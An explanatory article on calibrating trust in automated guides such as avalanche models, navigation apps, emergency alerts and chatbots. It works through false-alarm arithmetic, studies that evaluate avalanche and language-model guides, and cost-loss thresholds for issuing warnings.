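# Trust calibration between people and automated guides in mountain rescue and emergency navigation

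## What it means to trust an automated guide to the right degree

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in a system to how reliable the system is. Researchers first studied it among people who supervise machines at work, such as pilots and industrial plant operators. It now also matters to hikers, ski tourers and people who live beside rivers, because software produces or delivers much of the advice they get in danger. An automated guide is any system that gives a person a forecast, a warning or a route without a human composing each message. Examples include avalanche models, navigation apps, phone alerts, evacuation robots and chatbots.

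*Bridging the early warning to action gap requires building resilience at home* (2026), an article from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), cites a poll in which four in five people who had been through a disaster in the previous five years reported at least one warning beforehand. A warning helps only if people act on it, and that depends partly on trust.

Chatbots are the newest automated guides in the mountains. *Using AI to plan backcountry trips Is getting people into big trouble* (High Country News, 2026) reports that the share of visitors to Grand Teton National Park in Wyoming who say they use AI for travel information rose from zero to 26% in about a year, according to the park's superintendent. Rescue counts show no matching rise so far, with 312 search and rescue calls logged in Wyoming in 2026 when the article appeared, compared with 466 in 2025 and 377 in 2024.

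### Where the advice comes from

Automated guides differ in how they produce advice and in how they fail. An avalanche model is usually statistical. Its developers fit it to weather and snow records from past winters, paired with what forecasters or observers reported at the time, and it turns current measurements into a danger rating or a probability. It is weakest in conditions that were rare in those winters.

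A navigation app computes the shortest or quickest route from a map database, which stores paths as a network of segments with their lengths and sometimes their travel times. If a bridge has washed out and nobody has updated the database, the app can still route people over it.

Automatic phone alerts begin with a sensor network. In an earthquake system, seismometers near the source detect the first tremors, software estimates the earthquake's strength, and phones further away sound before the strong shaking arrives. Forecasters often still issue flood and storm alerts, and software delivers them. An evacuation robot leads people towards an exit using a stored floor plan or its own sensors. In one mock fire, people followed a robot that had already led them astray.

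A chatbot runs on a language model, which produces text by predicting what is likely to come next, based on patterns in its training text. Many chatbots can also search the web, but their route descriptions can read just as smoothly when no map supports them. In July 2026, two Lithuanian hikers in the Tatra Mountains of Poland asked ChatGPT for a faster way to a valley. According to the Digital Trends article *ChatGPT's hiking advice left two hikers stranded on a mountain in Poland*, the answer led them onto a traverse that required climbing experience neither of them had, and a helicopter had to bring them down.

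This section uses an invented phone app for ski tourers as an example. The slope app shows a map of the mountain and marks in red any slope it rates as unstable, meaning that a skier could set off an avalanche there. It leaves other slopes unmarked.

Official forecasts are much coarser. Warning services publish an avalanche danger level for each region, from 1 (low) to 5 (very high). *Avalanche Danger Scale*, the standard of the European Avalanche Warning Services (EAWS), bases the level on how stable the snowpack is, how widespread the weak spots are and how large the avalanches could be. EAWS defines a region as at least 100 square kilometres. The steps between levels are uneven, and EAWS estimates that level 3 is probably twice as dangerous as level 2. The slope app assesses the one slope in front of the skier, which a regional rating cannot do.

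### Trust and reliance

In ordinary speech, "trust" can mean a feeling or an act. Lee and See separate the two in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that later research still builds on. They define trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is whether the person then acts on the guide's advice. Lee and See connect trust to reliance with a chain borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs about the guide shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes action only where circumstances allow.

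Circumstances often keep people from acting on how much they trust a guide. Lee and See mention operators who trust a machine but have no time to engage it, or who find the effort greater than the benefit. A ski tourer may trust the slope app but leave her phone in her pocket because she doesn't want to take her gloves off at minus fifteen. Her companion may think the app is worthless but turn back at a red mark anyway to avoid an argument. An observer who recorded only their behaviour would misjudge how much each of them trusts the app.

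Real alerts can cause the same confusion. In July 2025, Alice Claiborne was staying at her mother's house by the Guadalupe River in Texas when her phone sounded after one in the morning. As CBS News Texas reported in *Too many Amber Alerts may be causing "notification fatigue"*, she ignored it because she thought it was an Amber Alert for a missing child, but it was a flash flood warning. Rising water trapped the family for days. They survived, but more than 100 other people died in the flood. Her account doesn't suggest that she doubted the weather service. She had stopped listening to the sound, so a more accurate flood forecast would not have helped her. She has proposed a separate tone for each kind of alert.

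Opting out of alerts is easier to interpret because it requires a decision. A study by the research group RAND found that 29.5% of Texans had opted out, the highest share of any state. People in the states that issued the most Amber Alerts were the most likely to opt out, both of those alerts and of other emergency alerts.

### Too much and too little

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the guide is in the conditions at hand. Lee and See plot a person's trust against the guide's capability. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal. Over-trust, where a person trusts the guide more than its reliability warrants, lies above it, and under-trust, which they call distrust, lies below it.

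More trust is not better in itself. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) makes this point against much of the research on explainable AI, which asks only whether an explanation raises trust. How much people trust a guide can change separately from how well their trust matches its reliability. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) simulated teams under several scenarios, and the unreliable robot ended up with the highest trust, although its team completed only a third of its tasks. The people in that study were simulated, but the result shows why a high trust score means little unless it is compared with the guide's record.

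In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named the corresponding errors in behaviour, calling overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". They also used "abuse" for a fault of designers and managers, who automate a task without due regard for the effects on the people involved. Over-trust tends to produce misuse and under-trust tends to produce disuse, but not always, because trust and reliance are distinct.

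The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* is a standard case of over-trust. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned on the way from Bermuda to Boston in June 1995, and the crew did not notice the ship drifting off course. It ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where the officers believed they were. None of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* lists the officers' overreliance on the automated features first in its statement of the cause.

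The 1997 crash of Korean Air flight 801 on Guam shows the harm of trusting an automated system too little. The aircraft flew into the ground on its approach, and 228 of the 254 people aboard died. The airport had a system to alert controllers when an aircraft came in too low, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had inhibited it. FAA's *Boeing 747-300*, the agency's account of the accident, gives "reliability concerns" as the reason, while FlightGlobal cites nuisance alerts. Investigators mainly blamed the crew, who flew the approach badly and failed to check one another, but the official findings that the FAA (2022) reproduces also hold that the inhibition contributed. The nuisance alerts were real, so some loss of trust was justified, but switching the alarm off amounted to giving it no trust at all, and the pilots, who might have heeded it, had no say.

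Automation bias, a narrower idea than over-trust, is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence. According to EAWS, typical signs of danger include fresh avalanches nearby, cracks that shoot through the snow and a "whumpf" as the snowpack settles. A skier who hears the whumpf, checks her phone, sees no red mark and skis on is showing automation bias.

Trust that is right on average is not enough. Lee and See add that trust should have resolution, meaning it shifts noticeably when the guide's capability shifts, and specificity, meaning it attaches to a particular function at a particular time. Suppose a slope app is good in cold, dry snow and poor during a spring thaw. A skier who trusts it moderately all year may have the right level of trust on average, but trusts it too little in cold, dry snow and too much during the thaw.

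### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Judging how much trust the slope app deserves starts with four counts. A hit is a red mark on an unstable slope. A miss is an unstable slope with no mark. A false alarm is a red mark on a stable slope. The fourth count is of stable slopes with no mark. The base rate is how often the danger occurs regardless of any warning, here the share of all slopes that are unstable.

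Philip Ebert, a philosopher at the University of Stirling, worked through this arithmetic for the stability tests that skiers do by hand in the snow. Ebert (2018), in *Bayesian reasoning in avalanche terrain*, assumes that 1 slope in 100 is unstable, that a test catches 80% of the unstable ones, and that it wrongly condemns 10% of the stable ones. He calls these ballpark figures, and the published hit rates that he cites run from 56% to 94%. If the slope app performed at that level, a thousand slopes would divide like this:

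| | Unstable slopes | Stable slopes |
|---|---|---|
| Red mark | 8 hits | 99 false alarms |
| No mark | 2 misses | 891 |

Only 8 of the 107 marks are right, about 1 in 13, so the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by an event, is roughly 93%. The app still catches four unstable slopes in five, though most people would call it broken. The ratio is high because stable slopes are so much more common than unstable ones that even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than hits. A red mark still raises the chance that a slope is unstable from 1 in 100 to 1 in 13, and the absence of a mark lowers it to about 1 in 450.

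Whether a 1 in 13 chance is reason enough to turn back depends on the stakes. Ebert assumes that about 1 in 10 people caught in a sizeable avalanche die. On his figures, a single run down a marked slope would carry about a 1 in 130 chance of death, which a skier could avoid by taking a detour. The cost-loss threshold is the chance of harm above which a precaution is worth taking.

Some automated guides give a probability rather than a single answer. Their forecasts are calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the event happens, so that about one in ten of all the slopes rated at 10% is unstable. Calibration in this sense describes the guide, whereas calibrated trust describes the person using it. If 1% of slopes are unstable, an app that rates every slope at 1% is calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone choose a slope because it lacks discrimination, the ability to tell dangerous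 cases from safe ones. Users can also have discrimination, which they show by following good advice and rejecting bad advice.

### What an emergency changes

The idea of calibrating trust developed around operators, who generally have training on their machine, use it every working day, and see what it does when it errs. Someone who consults an automated guide in the mountains or in a flood has much less basis for judging how far to trust it.

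There is little time to act. Claiborne's family had no way out by the time they understood what was happening. The dangers are also rare, so people seldom see the guide's errors. By Ebert's figures, a ski tourer who does sixty runs a season, all on slopes that the slope app leaves unmarked, would meet an unstable one about once in seven seasons. Until then, in her experience, the app would never have been wrong when it showed nothing.

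Experience can also lead a skier to trust warnings too little. Ebert imagines a careful skier named Christelle who obeys her stability tests on days of moderate danger and sees less cautious people ski the slopes she avoided, nearly always without harm. She concludes that the tests are no good. This is the cry-wolf effect, in which earlier false alarms make people respond less to warnings. On a day of high danger, if 4 slopes in 100 are unstable, a warning from the same test is right 1 time in 4 (Ebert prints 1 in 5, but his inputs give 1 in 4), yet she has learned to ignore it. Ebert calls avalanche terrain a "wicked" learning environment because people who pay attention to the feedback can learn the wrong lesson from it.

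Lastly, many users cannot judge the advice they get. An experienced ski tourer can compare a red mark with the slope itself, but a beginner has only the mark. Chatbots make this worse because, on any subject, their false statements can be as persuasive as their true ones. Chris Flathmann, who studies AI in search and rescue at Clemson University, told High Country News that people can become so absorbed in working with such a system that they stop thinking critically, and that they cannot catch its errors on a topic they don't know. Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (2026) describes the rescue of three novices who had relied on Google's chatbot Gemini.

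Some researchers doubt that calibration is the right aim in such settings. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, describe a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm coming. An AI tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust matched the tool's reliability but did not keep her safe, because the length of the path was the wrong thing to ask about. She might have waited, turned back or called someone with more experience. Benk and Sokol argue that calibration presupposes a settled question with a checkable answer, and that many real decisions have neither.

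The objection limits the idea of calibration but does not refute it. Benk and Sokol themselves accept calibration for well-defined problems, and whether a slope is unstable is close to being one. But a skier who gives each red mark the right weight can still be out too late in the day, with a tired partner and no other way down.

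## Measuring how reliable the guide is where it will be used

People can match their trust to a guide's reliability only if someone has measured that reliability. In a sound test, the testers choose the event the guide should predict, collect cases from the conditions in which people will use it, compare it with the best source people already have, and report calibration and discrimination separately.

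### The event and the cases

The meaning of a score depends on which event the guide is tested against. For the slope app, the event could be an avalanche that a skier sets off, one that comes down by itself, or a block of snow breaking in a hand test, and the same red marks would score differently against each. For an earthquake alert, such as the one built into Android phones, testers have to decide how strong the shaking must be, and where, for it to count. Timing also matters, because a red mark for noon tomorrow depends on a weather forecast, whereas one for the current hour can use measured snowfall.

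Test cases should resemble the ones users will meet. A test on open slopes in January is little help to a skier judging the guide on a wooded slope in April. The guide should also have only the information it would have had on the day. Developers who test it on last winter's conditions with corrected weather records give it better inputs than any skier's phone had at the time.

The sample also needs danger in the right proportion. Suppose the slope app flags 90% of unstable slopes and 10% of stable ones, and that the developers try it on 1,000 slopes on a quiet day and 1,000 on a dangerous day:

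| | Quiet day: 2% of slopes unstable | Dangerous day: 20% unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable slopes | 20 | 200 |
| Hits | 18 | 180 |
| False alarms | 98 | 80 |
| Red marks that are right | 18 of 116 (15.5%) | 180 of 260 (69%) |
| Unmarked slopes that are unstable | 2 of 884 (0.23%) | 20 of 740 (2.7%) |

The app works equally well on both days, but on the dangerous day a red mark is more than four times as likely to be right, and an unmarked slope is about twelve times as likely to be unstable.

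A sample with too many unstable slopes can mislead even the developers. If they tested the app on a statistically convenient sample of 500 unstable and 500 stable slopes, 450 of its 500 red marks would be right. They could truthfully report that 90% of warnings were correct, but on a quiet day, when far fewer slopes are unstable, only 15.5% would be. The share of unstable slopes that the app catches and the share of stable slopes that it wrongly flags vary less from day to day, although they can also change if one kind of instability is harder to model.

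### Calibration and discrimination

If the app gives a probability instead of a red mark, the testers can sort its forecasts by the stated chance and count how many slopes in each group turn out to be unstable. The result is a reliability table. Here is an invented one for 1,000 slopes, 20 of them unstable:

| Stated chance | Slopes | Unstable | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 800 | 4 | 0.5% |
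| 4% | 150 | 6 | 4% |
| 40% | 50 | 10 | 20% |

Comparing the first column with the last shows how well calibrated the app is. It is well calibrated on the slopes it rates as safer, but it states twice the actual danger on those it rates worst. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps between the two columns, weighting each by its number of slopes. That average is only one percentage point here, because only 50 slopes have the 20-point gap. Skiers most need the number to be right on those slopes, so a reader should look at the table as well as the average.

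Discrimination depends on how the app ranks the slopes. The top group contains half of the unstable slopes and 4% of the stable ones. Given one unstable and one stable slope picked at random, the app would have rated the unstable one higher about 84% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing.

The developers could fix the calibration in an afternoon by printing 20% wherever the app now prints 40%, but making the app better at telling slopes apart would take better data or a better model. The new figure would also be right only while the base rate stays the same. On a day when ten times as many slopes are unstable, it would be too low.

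### Agreement with human forecasters

The official danger level, which human forecasters set, is the best existing source on avalanche danger, so an obvious test of a model is to count how often it gives the same level. *Assessing the performance and explainability of an avalanche danger forecast model* (Pérez-Guillén, Techel and colleagues, 2025) reports this test for a Swiss model in its first live season, the winter of 2020–21. The model has 1,000 decision trees, each of which estimates the probability of each danger level from weather data and a simulation of the snowpack. It then picks the level with the highest average probability. During the 138-day test, one member of the warning service monitored the output, and nobody used it to write the public bulletin.

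On the slopes and elevations that the bulletin listed as most dangerous, the model gave the published level 70% of the time. A model that gave "level 3" every day would have matched about 39% of the time. Nearly all the mismatches were by one level. Depending on the direction of the slope, the model was one level lower than the bulletin in 21% to 28% of cases and one level higher in 4% to 11%.

This agreement is weak evidence of reliability, partly because the developers trained the model on 20 years of forecasters' danger levels, so it can match forecasters by repeating their mistakes. When the model and the bulletin disagree, the comparison cannot show which was wrong. In February 2021 the model's danger value at the Weissfluhjoch station, above Davos, fell from 3 to 1.5 while the bulletin came down gradually from the top of level 3. The model's values generally dropped faster than the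 bulletin's when forecasters were worried about a persistent weak layer, a fragile layer buried in older snow. Pérez-Guillén and colleagues suspect that the model gave too little weight to the stability of the snowpack because recent snowfall dominated its predictions, but they add that the forecasters may have been too cautious.

The live test exposed a fault that a rerun with measured weather would have hidden. In mid-March 2021 the weather model underestimated a snowfall at Weissfluhjoch, so the danger model's forecasts were too low. The danger model's estimates from measured snow were closer to level 4, the level given in the bulletin. The test would be hard to repeat in Switzerland now, because every forecaster there has had access to the danger model since the following winter, and agreement between the model and the bulletin may partly reflect its influence on them.

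### Scoring models and forecasters against avalanches

A fairer test scores the model and the forecasters against something neither produces, such as recorded avalanches. *Can model-based avalanche forecasts match the discriminatory skill of human danger-level forecasts?* (Techel, Purves and colleagues, 2025) used avalanches recorded over three Swiss winters, 2022–23 to 2024–25. The data covered 2,977 natural avalanches and 1,223 triggered by people, 386 of which caught at least one person. All were dry-snow slab avalanches, and the study included small ones only if they caught someone.

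The researchers tested three models. One predicts the danger level and is the model from the 2020–21 live test. Another estimates whether a person could trigger the weakest layer in the snowpack, and a third estimates the chance of a natural avalanche. They used only forecasts that the models had produced live, at three in the afternoon for noon the next day, without correcting the errors.

Avalanche records show where avalanches were reported, but they can't establish where none happened. A slope without a report may have been stable, avalanched unseen, or been unstable with nobody there to trigger it. Techel and colleagues therefore picked 709 reference points across the Swiss Alps, mostly at random within the elevations where avalanches usually start, without claiming that no avalanches had happened there. They recorded each model's forecasts at these points on every available day for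 slopes facing north, east, south and west. These forecasts show how often the models predict each degree of danger in ordinary circumstances.

The researchers then sorted the forecasts into bands and calculated an event ratio for each band:

*event ratio = avalanches in the band ÷ reference cases in the band*

Dividing this ratio by the same ratio for all bands together shows how frequent avalanches are in the band relative to the average. If a band holds 10% of the reference cases but 50% of the avalanches, avalanches are five times as frequent there as on average. When a model discriminates well, the ratio climbs steeply from the lowest band to the highest.

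The ratio rose with the predictions of all three models. Between the lowest and highest predictions, the ratio for natural avalanches rose 72-fold for the instability model and 266-fold for the natural-avalanche model. To compare the models with people, the researchers used the finer steps of the Swiss bulletin, which divides the levels above 1 into a lower, middle and upper part, and cut each model's predictions into bands of matching size. For natural avalanches, each step up the human scale typically multiplied the ratio by 2.20 to 2.26, compared with 1.63 for the instability model, 2.0 for the danger-level model and 2.07 for the natural-avalanche model. For avalanches that people triggered, each step multiplied the ratio by 1.53 to 1.67 on the human scale and by 1.46 and 1.48 for the two models that apply. The human lead was statistically clear in every comparison except the one with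 the natural-avalanche model.

However, the forecasters had seen the models' output before they wrote the bulletin, and they had field reports that the models lacked. The small lead is therefore closer to a measure of what people add to the models than to a direct comparison of the two. These figures don't show how the forecasters would have done alone.

The event ratio measures discrimination but not calibration. For example, half of the instability model's predictions at the reference points were 0.47 or higher, although avalanches at any given point are rare. The predictions are useful for ranking places, but a skier who read them as the probability of setting off an avalanche would greatly overestimate the risk.

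People's own caution also distorts the counts. At level 4 the ratio for human-triggered avalanches fell, probably because few people went out. If skiers heed a good warning, fewer avalanches follow it, and the warning looks worse in the statistics. Counts of natural avalanches don't have this problem.

These results don't show how reliable the slope app would be. Techel and colleagues stress that their predictions, interpolated between about 140 weather stations, are not specific to a slope, however precise they look on a map. The models also assess only dry-snow avalanches, so the test leaves out the spring thaw, and few mountain ranges have as many weather stations as the Swiss Alps.

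Observers also miss many avalanches, and satellites could fill some of the gaps. In *Data-driven Prediction of Satellite-observed Avalanche Activity from Snowpack Simulations*, Grahn, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) mapped avalanche debris in radar images of Norway and parts of Sweden and used the maps to train a model. Radar can detect debris in places that no observer visits, and its images don't depend on a forecaster's opinion. The researchers trained the model only once and have not yet tested it on a winter that wasn't used to develop it, so they claim no forecasting skill for it.

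### Language models with maps and fires

Developers can test an avalanche model on the one job it does. With a chatbot, choosing which event to measure and which cases to test is much harder, because a lost hiker can ask it anything. Most tests so far use simplified tasks.

In *Before We Trust Them* (2026), Han, Seo and colleagues ran map and fire-evacuation tasks 100 times each on five language models: OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Meta's small open model Llama 3 8B. The map tasks required drawing a route around obstacles on a grid of text characters. On the three grids with complete information, GPT-5 succeeded every time and Llama 3 failed every time, while GPT-4o succeeded in 80% of runs on the easy grid and 0% on the two harder ones. On a grid where the goal lay behind squares of unknown status, GPT-5 succeeded in 93% of runs, and its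 failures included forbidden diagonal moves.

The fire task described a burning building and offered four directions. In the easy version, all five models chose the exit every time. In the harder version, the user's important thesis materials were elsewhere in the building. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the exit in 67 of 100 runs, sent the user toward the thesis materials in 32, and in one chose a server room that was not in the description. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose the exit in all 100.

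A hundred runs of one question measure how consistently a model answers that question, not how well it would do across a hundred different fires. The published margin of error, 57% to 76%, covers only the variation between runs. The newer model was also not worse in general. It scored 93% and 73% on the two harder complete grids, where its predecessor scored zero. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that newer models solve the tasks they are capable of solving more consistently on repeated runs in every benchmark it covered except HealthBench, which tests health questions. A service should therefore rerun its safety tests whenever the model behind its guide changes, even if the new version is better at nearly everything else.

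All five of those models now have successors. *AI4Fire* (Zhao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on five wildfire tasks. One task was to predict how many people would be working on a fire the next day. Repeating today's number was off by an average of 14.6% of the fire's usual staffing. None of the six main models did better, and the best was off by 15.7%. The researchers gave no worked examples and did not adjust the models' reasoning settings, so a more careful set-up might score higher.

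Their fire-danger task shows the base-rate problem in practice. The sample came from a dataset that left out many of the days without fire, so fires followed in 34% of the cases, and the instructions did not mention this. The models' stated chances were off by 12 to 33 percentage points on average, while a simple forecast based on the month of the year was off by 4. When the researchers told the models the share of fires, the errors of the four commercial models fell to between 2.5 and 15 points, but someone forecasting a real fire season would not know that share in advance. The models were also worse at ranking cases by fire risk than a small conventional model trained for the task. On a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking, the best language model scored 0.70 and the conventional model scored 0.85.

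Access to data made the biggest difference. Each of the six models answered at most 16% of the questions about past fires correctly from memory, but at least 88% with a tool for searching the fire database. A chatbot's accuracy without web search is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy with web search, and testers should use the version that hikers will have on their phones.

The reference answers need checking too. Zhao and colleagues found 67 aerial images of fire in which the recorded temperature stopped at about 187 °C. The dataset counted fires as flaming only from 200 °C, so these were labelled as smouldering or absent, and a model that correctly recognised flames would have been scored as wrong.

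Conditions in an emergency also change while people are acting on the advice. *LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) built a simulated world from real data on six cities and gave nine models errands such as finding a place or planning a journey. Some errands came in two versions, a fixed one and one in which traffic, weather or opening hours changed along the way. Scores were 70% to 79% lower in the changing version, and a main cause was that the models did not look again after something had changed. Similarly, in *Guide Me Out* (Gonella, Menini and Guerini, 2026), two open models directed simulated civilians in evacuations on nine city maps, and more civilians ran into danger when the threats moved than when they stood still. The civilians were also language models, so the experiment does not show how frightened people would behave.

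Irrelevant details can change a model's choice. *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* (2026) tested 11 models that interpret images in simulated building emergencies. Swapping the names of two rooms, with everything else unchanged, altered which room 7 of them chose. Like the thesis materials, this result shows why a test needs many variants of each emergency. None of these experiments includes a mountain route, so the scores do not measure the skill hikers rely on when they ask a chatbot for a way down.

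### Replaying past emergencies

Running the guide on past emergencies can bring a test closer to real conditions without endangering anyone. Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues propose this in *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026) for crisis mapping, in which analysts use satellite images to show rescue teams where the flooding or damage is. Language-model agents, programs that plan a task and use software tools to carry it out, could do some of this mapping faster.

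Existing tests give little reason to let automated guides work alone. Angelidis and colleagues examined twelve benchmarks for agents that work with maps or satellite data. Only one repeated its runs, three included questions that the data could not answer, and none measured calibration. The benchmarks often counted finishing a task as success, but in one set-up GPT-4o completed about 80% of the tasks while only 25% of its tool calls were correct.

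They propose five stages, each of which an agent must pass before it moves on:

| Stage | What happens | What the agent must show |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Testers run each task five times and include some that have no answer | Steady correct answers, and a refusal when the data are not good enough |
| Replay | The agent works on archived emergencies with the images available at the time | Maps that match the analysts' own within the service's tolerance |
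| Shadow | The agent works during live events, but nobody outside sees its maps | Agreement with the analysts across types of event |
| Supervised use | Its maps go through normal quality control | Few rejections over a set period |
| Limited autonomy | It handles low-risk parts of the work alone | Continued quality, with permission withdrawn if it drifts |

The emergency service sets the pass marks. For the first stage, Angelidis and colleagues favour a strict measure, the chance that several runs of the same task are all correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 67 correct answers out of 100 in the fire task, so its chance of five correct runs in a row is only about 13% (67/100 × 66/99 × 65/98 × 64/97 × 63/96).

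Replay is possible because public archives hold the dated request for each past emergency, the images that existed at that moment and the maps that analysts delivered. But replay treats the analysts' maps as the correct answer, so an agent that spotted a flooded street they had missed would score lower. Scoring an agent by its agreement with avalanche forecasters has the same problem. Later ground surveys would make a better reference where they exist. The archives also contain only events for which someone requested a map, so they can't show how often an agent would raise a false alarm on an ordinary day.

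A language model may also have been trained on accounts of the disaster that include how it ended. *FutureSim* (2026), a forecasting test, avoids this by replaying only news events from after the model's training data ends. The same rule would work for archived emergencies, but it would leave few cases for a recent model, and testers would have to replace them with each new version of the model.

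Shadow running doesn't have the memory problem, and weather services already do something like it. According to *AICON* (2026), forecasters have compared AICON, a global machine-learning weather model, with the established models in their daily work since September 2025. Angelidis and colleagues report that no one has published a replay or shadow test of a crisis-mapping agent, and they conclude that for now such agents should only assist an analyst.

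## Choosing when the guide should warn

Tests measure how often a guide's warnings are right, but they don't show how likely a danger should be before the guide warns. The model behind the slope app can calculate the chance that each slope is unstable, and its developers must choose the chance at which a slope turns red. A lower threshold catches more unstable slopes but produces more false alarms. The right threshold depends on how the drawbacks of a precaution compare with the harm it prevents.

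### The cost-loss threshold

A precaution has a cost, C, which a person pays whether or not the danger arrives. Someone who skips it pays nothing unless the danger does arrive, and then suffers a loss, L. If the chance of danger is p, skipping the precaution costs pL on average. Taking it is cheaper when C is less than pL, or in other words when

*p > C/L*

The ratio C/L is the cost-loss threshold. Many precautions remove only part of the loss. If one averts a share e, a person who takes it pays C and still faces an average loss of p(1 − e)L. Comparing that total with pL gives a higher threshold:

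*p > C/(eL)*

Suppose a skier loses 1, the value of the run, if she turns back and 200 if she is caught in an avalanche. Suppose too that anyone who skis an unstable slope gets caught. Her threshold for turning back is then a 1/200, or 0.5%, chance that the slope is unstable. If the only way back crosses another slope that is half as risky, turning back removes only half the risk, and the threshold rises to 1%.

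On the quiet day in the earlier example, only 15.5% of red marks were right, but that is still 31 times the skier's threshold. If she obeyed every mark, she would turn back needlessly five or six times for each unstable slope she avoided, and obeying would still be worthwhile at up to 199 times. Brenda Mackie, in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from the Warning Research Centre at University College London, compares a warning to fire insurance, which is not wasted if the house never burns.

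The same prices show what the app is worth on each day:

| Average cost per 1,000 slopes, in lost runs | Quiet day | Dangerous day |
|---|---|---|
| Ski every slope | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| Turn back at every slope | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Turn back only at red marks | 516 | 4,260 |

On the quiet day the app is useful mainly for the slopes it leaves unmarked. Without it, the average risk of 2% would be reason enough to stay off every slope. With it, the skier can use the 884 unmarked slopes, where the risk is 0.23%. On the dangerous day an unmarked slope still has a 2.7% chance of being unstable, more than five times her threshold, so the absence of a mark is no reason to go. If she goes anyway, her expected loss is about four times what it would be if she stayed at home. Even if only one unstable slope in five released when she skied it, her expected loss would be 1,060, compared with 1,000 for staying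 at home.

The figure of 200 lost runs for getting caught is invented, and probably too low. If 1 in 10 people caught in a sizeable avalanche die, as Ebert assumes, that figure implies a death is no worse than losing 2,000 runs. If a skier thought getting caught was as bad as losing 2,000 runs, her threshold would be 0.05%, and even the unmarked slopes on the quiet day would be too risky.

A low false-alarm ratio is therefore a poor goal in itself. The reliability table covers 1,000 slopes, 20 of them unstable. If the app marks the two riskiest groups, it produces 200 red marks, of which 92% are false, and leaves 4 unstable slopes unmarked. If it marks only the riskiest group, it produces 50 marks, of which 80% are false, and leaves 10 unstable slopes unmarked. Suppose avoiding a marked slope counts as a loss of 1 and getting caught as a loss of 200. A skier who follows the marks then loses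 1,000 in the first case and about twice as much, 2,050, in the second, despite its lower false-alarm ratio.

### What the rule leaves out

The calculation treats each slope separately. A skier who does sixty runs a season, each with a chance of harm just under 0.5%, has about a one in four chance of getting caught each season. The rule still holds if the 200 covers everything she would lose, but people who estimate how bad one accident would be may not count all the winters they could lose. It helps to start from the risk over a whole season. Someone who does sixty runs and would accept a 2% chance of getting caught in a winter can accept about 0.03% per run.

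The calculation also covers only her own loss. An avalanche can bury her companions or a party lower down, and rescuers take risks to reach the victims. If those losses come to another 200, and turning back still means losing only her own run, the threshold falls to 0.25%.

Public warnings pose another problem because each one covers people with very different chances of harm. Until October 2007, the US National Weather Service (NWS) issued tornado warnings for whole counties, which are much larger than the area a tornado damages. According to *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*, Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under these warnings between 1996 and 2004, time worth $2.7 billion. The NWS then began issuing warnings for the likely track of each storm, which, according to the same paper, would shrink the warned area by 70%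 to 75%. Smaller warning areas spare people needless warnings without making forecasters wait for stronger evidence.

Finally, the rule depends on people continuing to respond to warnings. In the example of the 1,000 slopes, the lower threshold is better if skiers obey the marks equally often under both thresholds. If frequent false alarms make them obey less, the advantage shrinks, and it disappears once they obey about 35% less often than they would under the higher threshold. So the case for warning early depends partly on how strong the cry-wolf effect is.

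### Laboratory evidence on false alarms

The worry that false alarms make people less responsive to real ones has some basis. In Carnation, Washington, a siren that warns of a failure of the dam upstream sounded falsely eight times in four years. The first time, in July 2020, a loudspeaker told residents that the dam had failed, and many of them fled. Nautilus, a science magazine, reports that the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and waited, but nobody came. One resident who had expected to die in 2020 said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

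Those alarms came from a faulty system, so they carried no information about the dam. A false alarm from a sound forecast is different because the danger was more likely than usual. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tests how people respond to this second kind of false alarm. The dissertation it is based on, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), gives the full figures.

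Students at the University of Washington played the manager of a road maintenance company for sixty winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so the cost-loss threshold was 20%. LeClerc analysed 354 of the 388 participants, excluding those with outlying temperature estimates and those who salted every night, apparently to secure the minimum prize. A computer aid advised salting when the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Half of these groups also saw the chance of freezing, and a control group saw only the temperature forecast.

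| Aid advises salting from | False alarms / advice to salt | Freezing nights without advice to salt | False-alarm ratio | Trust, from 1 to 6 | Expected cost per night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 / 56 | 0 | 68% | 2.33 | $1,056 |
| 20% | 29 / 45 | 2 | 64% | 2.63 | $1,019 |
| 30% | 18 / 30 | 6 | 60% | 2.74 | $1,012 |
| 40% | 8 / 15 | 11 | 53% | 2.76 | $1,020 |

Trust rose as false alarms fell, but by less than half a point on the six-point scale. LeClerc measured reliance as how much more often people chose what the aid advised than the control group did, having seen no advice. Reliance was highest at the 20% and 30% thresholds. At 40%, where trust was highest, the advice made no difference to what people chose. Perhaps people had learned from the missed freezes to decide for themselves.

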